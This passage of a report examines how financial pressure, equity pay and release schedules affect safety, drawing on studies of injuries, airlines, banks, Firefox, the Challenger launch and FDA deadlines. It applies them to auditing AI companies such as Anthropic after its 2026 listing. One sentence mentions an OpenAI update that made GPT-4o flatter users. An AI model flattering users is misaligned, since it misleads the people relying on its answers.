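A company may also neglect safety because it cannot easily pay for it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined 43,721 annual injury records from sites run by 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. They compared each site with itself in other years to control for permanent differences between sites, such as the type of machinery. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points (one standard deviation in their sample), the injury rate rose by 5.6% the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

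Debt predicted later injuries but was unrelated to earlier ones, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warned against treating the result as strong evidence of causation. Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but that relationship disappeared when they compared each site only with itself over time.

They then looked for events that had changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

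- In 2004 a US law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Firms with foreign profits gained cash that similar firms without them did not.
- When credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, firms with a lot of debt due within the year suddenly had to find the money to repay it.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply during the 2000s, which changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses, such as factories that had nothing to do with oil.

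In each case, injury rates fell at firms that gained cash or rose at firms that lost it, compared with similar sites elsewhere. After adjusting for the size of each change, Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a one-standard-deviation improvement in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

All three comparisons have weaknesses. The sites in the credit-crisis comparison already differed in several ways before the crisis, including the trend in their injury rates. The oil comparison included only 19 oil companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched sites within the same industry, the tax-holiday estimate stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant in their linear model, though it remained significant in a second model designed for counts. The three results together are more persuasive than any one alone, because the events were unrelated and a rival explanation would have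 to account for all three.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer OSHA safety violations at firms with more debt, which seems to contradict this one. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it measured violations rather than injuries. A firm short of money could keep passing inspections while cutting things that inspectors don't check, such as staff time on safety committees. If so, an auditor who ranked these firms by regulatory violations would get the order wrong.

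Injuries also seem to cost companies money. An injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower firm value, although poor management could explain both. If injuries do reduce firm value, managers short of cash were giving up the long-term benefit of preventing them because it would arrive too late to help.

In these studies, most of the people hurt were the company's own employees, but an AI failure may do more harm to customers and strangers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam that found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, so the pattern may extend to customers.

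### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a more direct comparison, because their accidents endanger the public. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. The measure of profitability was the operating margin, or profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, in the year before the accidents. Rose's model has the form

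expected accidents = departures × exp(a − 0.969 × operating margin + other factors)

where a is a constant, and the other factors include average flight length, experience, the year and flying in Alaska. One standard deviation of the margin was 7.6 percentage points, or 0.076. Multiplying this by 0.969 gives about 0.074, so an airline whose margin was higher by that amount would expect roughly 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

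The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to attribute the result to some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

The relationship between profit and accidents was clearest among smaller airlines. For large ones, profit had no clear effect, although the data were too sparse to rule out the same effect at every size. Rose also examined 26 airlines' reports of hazardous events that caused no serious harm. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reports at small airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reports at large ones. Profitable large airlines may have been less safe, or they may have reported problems more conscientiously.

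Rose suggested that large airlines may have raised money more easily, or that inspectors may have watched them more closely. The best-funded AI companies should resemble the large airlines if access to money explains the result, but they may not if inspection does, since no regulator yet inspects AI companies as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines.

Studies before Rose's had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, possibly because they covered few airlines over short periods. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after the industry's 1978 deregulation and again reported an inverse relationship between profitability and accidents.

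Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found that accident risk was highest at airlines performing close to their profit targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes his analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious events.

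Rose and Madsen disagree most about airlines that are doing badly. Rose's model predicts more accidents as profits fall, whereas Madsen's predicts fewer once an airline has fallen far behind its target. Madsen argues that earlier studies produced inconsistent results because they tested for a linear relationship. Caskey and Ozel's data also fit a peak in injuries near the target, but Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence that loss of cash leads to injuries fits Rose's model better. Both effects could exist, because a shortage of money and the temptation of a nearby target are different pressures. An auditor should record the two pressures separately, since a single score for "financial pressure" could hide which one is affecting safety.

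Most of these effects are also small. Suppose an auditor sorted AI companies into two groups of equal size, one under high financial pressure and one under low. If the true difference in their incident rates was 12%, the auditor would need roughly 1,200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The injury studies had tens of thousands of records, but nobody has that many comparable incidents for a handful of frontier AI companies. Financial pressure might have a larger effect on AI safety than on factory injuries, but these studies cannot establish that.

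### Indicators that outsiders can read now

Outsiders can already read several of these indicators for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, it had to publish its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a long description of its business, finances and risks.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from cloud marketplaces, where customers buy its models through a large cloud company. In 2023 the share was 11%. These figures show how much Anthropic relies on companies such as Amazon to sell its models, but not what customers use the models for, which an auditor would need to know to predict the likely harms.

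Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, or about $550 million apiece. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article drawing on Reuters, adds that many of the company's other large customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time. Some investors had guessed that the two unnamed customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer rival companies' models. A customer that can switch easily puts pressure on Anthropic to keep up with competitors' releases. It could also use that power to demand a safer product, so the auditor should read the contracts and find out what these customers have asked for.

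Anthropic must pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Other published totals differ because they count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while other estimates put all computing commitments at about $800 billion. The most useful figure for an auditor is the amount the company must pay even if its sales fall.

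Fixed costs make a delayed release more expensive, because the company loses revenue without saving much. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. With the same costs and 10% less revenue, the share would have been 61%. But fixed costs also helped the company as it grew, since computing and infrastructure had been about twice its revenue a year earlier.

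A large reported loss may not mean that a company is under financial pressure. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that $34 billion of this was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion in cash on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. On those figures, Anthropic was not short of money in the sense that Cohn and Wardlaw studied. But its commitments are several times its cash, so it depends on continued growth to pay them.

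**Funding that depends on revenue.** Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to contracts attached to the October filing and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The targets are blacked out, which US rules allow for details that a company treats as private and that are not material to investors. For an incentive auditor, these numbers are among the most important in the filing, because if Madsen's pattern applies to AI companies, the risk would be greatest when Anthropic was close to a target. Without the numbers, an outsider cannot tell when that is.

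The same contracts include up to $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, which Anthropic can use to pay the chip company Broadcom for leased equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, which reduces pressure now but increases the amount it must eventually repay. An auditor should therefore compare the payment due dates with the planned release dates.

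*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and that its value later slipped closer to $1 trillion. Nolan also reports doubts about whether Anthropic can keep its safety culture as a public company. Now that Anthropic can miss analysts' forecasts, researchers will be able to repeat Caskey and Ozel's comparison for it each quarter. The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, may protect them from investors who want faster releases, but it does not stop the share price from falling.

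Other frontier companies are at different stages of going public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. OpenAI had also filed by then but will not list in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that observers now expected a 2027 listing. Until OpenAI lists, it has no quarterly results for shareholders to compare with a forecast, although its private investors may set their own targets. It also has less obligation to disclose its customers, commitments and funding conditions. An outsider who ranked the companies on public documents today would find more signs of pressure at Anthropic largely because it has had to disclose more.

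## Pay, bonuses and equity

A company's need for revenue affects safety only through the people who run its tests and approve its releases. At AI companies, these people receive much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), so their wealth depends on what investors think the company is worth. Sales targets, cash bonuses and the prospect of losing shares by resigning can add to the pressure.

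### Why a stock option rewards risk

A stock option is the right to buy a share in the future at a price set today, called the exercise price. If the share price rises above the exercise price, the holder can buy at the lower price and keep the difference. If it falls below, the holder lets the option lapse and pays nothing. Morgenson (2015) calls this a "heads-I-win, tails-I-barely-lose arrangement".

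Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. One executive has options on 10,000 shares with an exercise price of $100, and another owns 10,000 shares outright. The company can spend three more months testing a product, which would raise the share price to $105. Or it can release the product now, with an even chance that the price rises to $130 or falls to $60.

| Decision and outcome | Share price | Option holder | Shareholder |
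|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | $105 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Release now, goes well | $130 | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Release now, goes badly | $60 | $0 | −$400,000 |
| Release now, average | $95 | +$150,000 | −$50,000 |

Releasing now lowers the company's average value, so the shareholder does better by testing. The option holder still expects to make three times as much by releasing now than by testing.

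The effect depends on the exercise price. At $20, the option holder would average $750,000 from an immediate release and $850,000 from testing, and so would choose to test. An option with an exercise price far below the share price behaves almost like a share, because the holder has a lot to lose. An auditor who counts options without checking their exercise prices could badly misjudge the incentive.

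Boards grant options partly because they think executives are too cautious. A chief executive whose gamble fails may lose their job and reputation, whereas a shareholder with a hundred investments loses little. A modest grant might only cancel out that caution, so finding out whether options make companies less safe requires evidence.

### Option pay and product recalls

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, looked for that evidence in product recalls. They studied 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2011. The NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the research, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, lists the industries as food, drinks and medical devices, which produced over 85% of the recalls in that period. The researchers counted only the FDA's two more serious classes of recall, which leave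 out products unlikely to harm anyone.

The study compared the proportion of each chief executive's total pay that came as options with the company's recalls in the following year. Options were valued when granted, and the proportion was averaged over two years. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls. The relationship was statistically significant, but a board can't tell from significance alone how many recalls it would avoid by cutting options.

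The link was strongest among new chief executives and weaker among long-serving ones. Founders were "more or less immune", says Adam Wowak in *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a university news article about the study. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. But founders also tend to own many shares already, so a few more options may hardly change what they stand to gain or lose. If this explains their immunity, a founder with few shares would respond to options like any other chief executive.

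The researchers measured pay before recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused the pay, but a third factor could have caused both. For example, a board that wants rapid growth may grant more options and also approve more new products, which are more likely to have faults. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

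Wowak and colleagues also did not test restricted stock, which has since become common. An executive receives these shares only after meeting a condition, such as staying for several years. According to Gilroy, options fell from around half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15–20% by 2015, and companies replaced them largely with restricted stock. Wowak and colleagues expected restricted stock to be safer, because its holder loses money when the share price falls.

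### Bank pay before the 2008 crisis

Banks are a test of that expectation because many of their chief executives owned a lot of stock when the financial crisis began. After the crisis, many politicians and regulators blamed bankers' pay. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" for the claim that pay programmes led banks to take excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

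Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested the idea on 95 US banks. They calculated how much value each chief executive's shares and options would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. The median gain at the end of 2006 was about $500,000. They then compared these figures with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if poorly designed pay had caused the losses. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's stake was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz detected no harmful effect from option pay. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns, but that relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences such as the banks' size.

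More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares in 2007 and 2008. On average, the chief executives lost $31.5 million in the collapse, about half of what their shares had been worth, though the median loss was about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives mistakenly believed that the risks they took were good for shareholders.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) reply in *The Wages of Failure* that losses in 2008 are only part of the account, because executives had been cashing out equity for years before the crisis. They added up, in 2009 dollars, what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out since 2000.

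| Top five executives | Holdings at the start of 2000 | Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Net share sales, 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | about $800 million | $327 million | $1,106 million |
| Lehman Brothers | about $600 million | $164 million | $850 million |

The two banks' executive teams received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion in cash, far more than their holdings had been worth at the start. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper between the share price's peak and the bankruptcy, but had received about $520 million from bonuses and share sales. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses, although the profits that had justified them largely vanished.

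Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming. But they argue that someone who cashes out every year gains from a strategy that raises profits now and risks a disaster at some unknown later date. They conclude that the executives' losses do not rule out this motive, but they do not claim to have shown that it drove the banks' decisions. They studied only two banks, both of which failed, and the two chief executives had the largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample.

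Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday’s Heroes*, propose that the causation runs the other way, from risk to pay. In their model, a manager owns a fraction β of the company, and the company's value swings by a typical amount σ. The manager dislikes risk to a degree r. To hire this manager, the company has to offer

pay = value of the next-best job + cost of effort + ½rβ²σ²

The last term compensates the manager for an uncertain income. Because σ is squared, if this term is $1 million at one bank, it is $4 million at a bank whose value swings twice as much and whose manager has the same ownership stake. Riskier banks would then pay more even if pay had no influence on how much risk they took.

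Cheng and colleagues compared the pay of the top five managers at US financial companies from 1992 to 2008, adjusted for company size and type, with how risky each company had been in earlier years or when it first listed its shares. One of their risk measures was how strongly the share price moved with the stock market. A company one standard deviation higher on that measure paid its managers 0.27 standard deviations more. But managers' ownership stakes were no larger at risky companies, which fits the model.

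They also found no link between high pay and the usual signs that managers have escaped shareholders' control, such as strong takeover defences. Large institutional investors held more of the risky, high-paying companies, which suggests that some shareholders wanted the risk. But using early risk to explain later pay doesn't fully settle which caused the other, because a company could have had an aggressive pay culture from the start that made it risky then and kept its pay high afterwards.

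These findings are compatible. Risky banks may have had to pay more, their chief executives may have believed in what they were doing, and frequent cashing out may still have made it easier for them not to worry about distant losses. All three papers weaken the case for a popular remedy, making executives think like shareholders. Bank shareholders could profit from risks while deposit insurers and taxpayers bore some of the losses. Shareholders in an AI company could likewise profit from a release that endangers other people, so a chief executive who owns many shares and no options may still approve it.

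### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Public records of pay usually cover only a company's highest-paid executives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz could examine only five people per bank, which left out the traders and mortgage officers whom the US Federal Reserve also suspected of responding to bad incentives. At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, the harm came from the branches, whose staff these records would not usually cover.

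Wells Fargo gave its branch staff targets for selling accounts, cards and other products to existing customers. In September 2016, US regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million because employees had opened around two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the previous five years for doing this, but had kept the targets they were trying to meet.

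An investigation published by the bank's independent directors in April 2017 found that misconduct rose as the targets became harder to reach. Managers spoke of "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to succeed. Employees who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure from their managers and fear of losing their jobs, and blamed bonuses less.

An auditor who read only Wells Fargo's bonus plans would therefore have missed much of the pressure. Asking what proportion of staff met their targets, and what happened to those who didn't, would have revealed more. At an AI company, the comparable target might be for daily users or for features released per quarter. If half the teams can meet it only by skipping a safety review, the company has a problem even if nobody earns a bonus.

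Wells Fargo's false accounts were easy to count once someone looked, because each had a customer who could deny opening it. An engineer who runs a shorter test to meet a target leaves no similar evidence.

### Paying executives for safety

Boards can also include safety in the bonus plan, as the drilling company Transocean did. Its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, Transocean nevertheless described 2010 as the best year for safety in its history. Safety counted for a quarter of the executives' bonus formula, and they received about two-thirds of the maximum for that part. After a public outcry, they donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

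Transocean could make this claim because its formula relied on company-wide incident rates. Suppose a company records 200 injuries in one year. The next year it has 30 fewer falls and cut hands, but an explosion kills eleven people. Its total drops to 181, an improvement of almost 10%. Giving deaths more weight would help, but only after people had died. In most years there is no explosion, and the formula gives the same result whether the company prevented one or was lucky.

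An AI company could make the same mistake by paying a bonus for fewer harmful chatbot answers. The number of harmful answers may fall steadily while the company does less to prevent a rare, catastrophic failure. If the two kinds of safety work compete for the same engineers, the multitask model predicts that the bonus would make such a failure more likely.

Bonuses for low injury counts can also discourage people from reporting injuries. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed safety incentive schemes in 2012 and found little research on them. Two studies had examined whether such schemes affect reporting and found no relationship, but several experts thought schemes based on injury rates discourage it. Without reliable reporting, researchers cannot easily tell whether a bonus prevented injuries or only hid them, which weakens the case for safety-linked pay.

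A board could instead reward actions that staff control, such as finishing planned tests or fixing reported faults by an agreed date. Teams can game these measures too, for example by running easy tests, but the measures at least avoid penalising people who report a problem.

Companies can also make executives wait for their money. Wowak suggests that chief executives could hold their shares for several years after exercising a stock option. But Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait five years before selling most stock awards. Because the banks made new awards every year, older ones also became available every year, and the executives sold shares throughout the period. A waiting period works better when it lasts as long as the risk can take to appear, or when the company can reclaim the money afterwards. Bank losses took several years to appear, and nobody knows how long a dangerous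 flaw in an AI model could stay hidden.

### Equity at AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing made its staff's incentives unusually visible. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. The company sold its shares at $83. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the total value of employees' equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

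Most of these employees have less than the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million, which would put the typical holding nearer $10 million. A 10% fall in the share price would still cost someone with $10 million in shares about $1 million.

Most of these options no longer encourage gambling in the way the opening example describes. If Anthropic's share price halved from $83 to $41.50, the value of an option with an exercise price of $2.91 would fall from $80.09 to $38.59, a loss of 52%, compared with 50% for a shareholder. New options can still encourage gambling, because companies usually set the exercise price at the current share price. An auditor should therefore separate recent grants from old ones and check which people involved in releases hold mostly recent grants.

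Employees with this much to lose have a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but also to avoid a delay that would disappoint investors. The share price reacts to a delay at once, whereas a disaster may never happen or may come after they have sold. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic announces its 2026 earnings. A setback in the months before that announcement would be especially costly to them. An auditor could check whether any major releases fall in those months, and whether safety reviews took as long as usual.

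Wealth could also make people more independent. Someone who has sold $1 million of shares depends less on their salary, so they can more easily risk angering a manager. No published study of AI companies shows which effect is stronger.

*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. They also have identical numbers of options and of restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. According to Anthropic's registration statement, "each co-founder is paid equal compensation". A founder who argues for a delay therefore doesn't fall behind the others in pay, which could happen at a company that gave its head of products a larger reward for growth.

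But equal stakes also mean that no founder is financially neutral. Fore puts each stake at about $19.9 billion, so a 1% change in the share price is worth about $200 million to each founder. For the median bank chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, the same change was worth $500,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a salary of $1.4 million, which is less than a hundredth of what a 1% change is worth to him, so an auditor who concentrated on salary would miss a much larger incentive.

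The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, although the pledges are not legally binding. If they do, their personal gain from a 1% rise falls to about $40 million. They may still want the pledged 80% to grow, for the sake of the causes that will receive it. Wowak and colleagues' finding about founders offers limited reassurance because it concerned the effect of options, and almost all of the Anthropic founders' wealth is in ordinary shares.

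### The cost of leaving

Equity also affects whether employees feel free to resign or to speak publicly. It usually "vests", or becomes the employee's property, only after they have stayed at the company for a set time, so resigning just before a vesting date is expensive.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. He left after four months, two months before his stock would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Giving up the shares makes it more likely that he meant what he said. However, he still had some financial interest, because he held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival.

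Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His departure is therefore not evidence that the company's incentives had already caused a failure, but it does show that an unvested award does not silence everyone. It is harder to find out how many people such awards do silence, because an employee who waits two months and then says nothing attracts no press coverage. An auditor could compare resignation dates with vesting dates. If safety staff leave in clusters shortly after vesting, some of them had probably wanted to leave earlier.

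In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, which employers normally cannot take back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed. OpenAI then removed the clause and released former employees from their promises.

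Altman's statement leaves open how much the clause mattered, because a threat can work without being carried out. The clause also penalized speaking but not leaving, so worried employees could leave quietly without losing anything. This hinders an auditor more than an ordinary vesting rule does, since former employees are among the best sources on how a company treats its safety staff. A company may promise whistleblower protection to the same people whose exit agreements forbid them to talk. The auditor should ask for the agreements that people actually signed, and check whether the company can refuse to let former staff sell their shares, because in a private company that could be as effective as taking the shares away.

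### Disclosure of safety-linked pay

No frontier AI company appears to have disclosed executive pay that depends on the safety of its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that some of the stock units promised to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, depended on their staying at the company and others on its stock market listing. Gerut describes the same conditions and mentions none about safety.

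Elon Musk has two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Neither has a safety condition, although a board that can define these non-financial goals could presumably also define one based on safety tests.

Microsoft comes closest to tying pay to AI safety. In 2024 it announced that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses. But that covers the security of its products in general, and a model that is secure against intruders can still be dangerous.

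Given what happened at Transocean, not having a safety bonus isn't necessarily a fault. A company with no bonus for safety or speed may have better incentives than one with both. Outsiders can't make that comparison yet. Anthropic's pay tables leave out five of its seven founders, including its chief science officer, because the company does not count them as executive officers. OpenAI does not have to publish comparable tables until it goes public. Neither company's public documents would normally include the pay of the less senior managers who decide how long a safety test should run.

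## Release schedules and deadline pressure

People whose pay depends on growth have a reason to hurry, and the release schedule shows how much time they leave for safety work. Release frequency is easy for outsiders to measure but is a poor indicator on its own, because a company that makes ten small releases a year may test each one thoroughly while another rushes its only large one.

### Firefox's six-week releases

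In 2011 Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the web browser Firefox, replaced large, infrequent releases with a smaller one every six weeks. Under the old system, developers who missed a release with a feature had to wait a long time for the next one, so they had a strong reason to rush. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Foutse Khomh and colleagues list the reduced pressure to rush among the arguments for rapid releases, but they add that nobody had yet shown that quality improved.

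Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox versions from before and after the move to a shorter release cycle. They measured the crash rate, the proportion of bugs that appeared after release, and the median uptime, or how long the browser typically ran before crashing. With the shorter cycle, users did not encounter significantly more post-release bugs, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after starting. A longer version of the study also counted bugs found before release and again found no significant increase. The researchers attribute some of the results to developers combining their code more often and leaving harder bugs for later versions.

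A proportion of bugs does not show how serious they were, because a misplaced button counts the same as a flaw that exposes passwords. An auditor who used this measure for AI models would have to grade faults by the harm they could do.

Crash figures from the time also show no sign that faster releases made Firefox less stable. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by a Firefox contributor, reports 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for version 4.0.1, the last before rapid releases began, and 1.4 and 1.6 for the next two versions. Robert Kaiser, who tracked Firefox's crashes, replied that such numbers are "so shaky", partly because they also depend on how much malware is on users' computers.

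Kaiser attributed the result to each version still having 12 weeks of stabilisation, when developers fix faults instead of adding features. Those 12 weeks fit a six-week schedule only because the versions overlapped. The table applies Mozilla's timetable to four successive versions, counting from the week when the first one entered stabilisation.

| Version | Stabilisation starts | Release | Weeks since previous release | Weeks of stabilisation |
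|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | week 0 | week 12 | – | 12 |
| Second | week 6 | week 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | week 12 | week 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Fourth | week 18 | week 30 | 6 | 12 |

Mozilla released a version every six weeks but had 12 weeks to test each one, so two versions were in stabilisation at any time. An outsider who knew only the release dates might guess that each version had six weeks of testing. Even the 12-week figure doesn't show how much staff time each version received. If Mozilla had ten testers who split their time equally between the two versions, each version would get 60 tester-weeks. If Mozilla then released every three weeks and kept the 12-week period, four versions would overlap and each would get only 30. An auditor should therefore record staff time as well as the number of days.

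A release that changes less may need less testing. This is often true of a browser, where developers can see which lines of code they altered. It applies less reliably to an AI model, because a modest update can change how the model behaves in every conversation, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users.

Frequent releases can also move work to customers. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, 2013) reported that businesses lacked time to stabilise their own systems between Firefox upgrades, and that customer support costs were rising. A hospital that checks each new version of an AI model before using it would have the same difficulty. The paper also noted that studies disagreed on whether rapid releases speed up or slow down bug fixing.

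Mozilla's experience may not apply to a company with impatient investors, because a non-profit loses less by holding back a feature for six weeks. The Firefox studies still show that an auditor should not treat a short interval between releases as a hazard in itself.

### The space shuttle's flight rate

Mozilla could make its releases smaller as it made them more frequent, but NASA could not do the same with space shuttle flights, because each one needed a crew, a vehicle and months of preparation.

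According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA began to speed up launches as planned after the shuttle's test flights ended in 1982. One early plan was to fly a mission every week. NASA cut that target several times, but in 1985 it still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985, and even those strained its capabilities, because it had not provided the resources the schedule required. With the same resources and 24 flights a year, each flight would have had 38% of the staff time and equipment that a flight had in 1985.

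The commission blamed part of the pressure on the country's dependence on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* quotes the commission's conclusion that this created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources. It also asked for strict controls on late changes to the cargo, because each change disrupted the schedule and the crew's training.

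NASA's safety staff had little part in the final decisions about launching the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, managers and engineers held a teleconference about whether to go ahead. They worked for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and Thiokol, which built them. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative, and that none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. Everyone at the meeting therefore had some responsibility for getting the shuttle launched. A safety officer might not have stopped the launch, since engineers were already objecting to it.

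As described earlier, Vaughan disputes the commission's view that managers knowingly broke the rules, but the evidence about the flight rate doesn't depend on who is right. NASA published its projection in 1985, so an auditor could have compared it with the agency's staff and spare parts before anyone died. The comparison would have shown that the agency was under strain, but not whether or when it would lose a shuttle, since NASA flew all nine of that year's missions without losing one.

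An auditor can compare the number of releases an AI company plans for the next year with the safety staff and computing power available to test them. If the company plans to double its releases without adding testers, it has decided to halve the testing for each one, even if no manager has said so.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A fixed deadline might matter more than the overall pace, because it puts pressure on any decisions still open when it arrives. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in 2008 using decisions by the FDA, which has worked to deadlines since 1992. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. By 2008 these fees provided about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

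The researchers looked for serious safety problems in drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice on the label about severe risks. In their first figures, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 3% of the others.

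The FDA objected immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready" (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). The researchers rechecked their data and at first stood by their results.

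A few months later Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had pointed out, including four or five missing black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had errors too. He put the raw data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures:

| Analysis | Problems near a deadline | Problems at other times | Difference | Odds ratio |
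|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 11 points | 5.3 |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 10 points | 3.4 |

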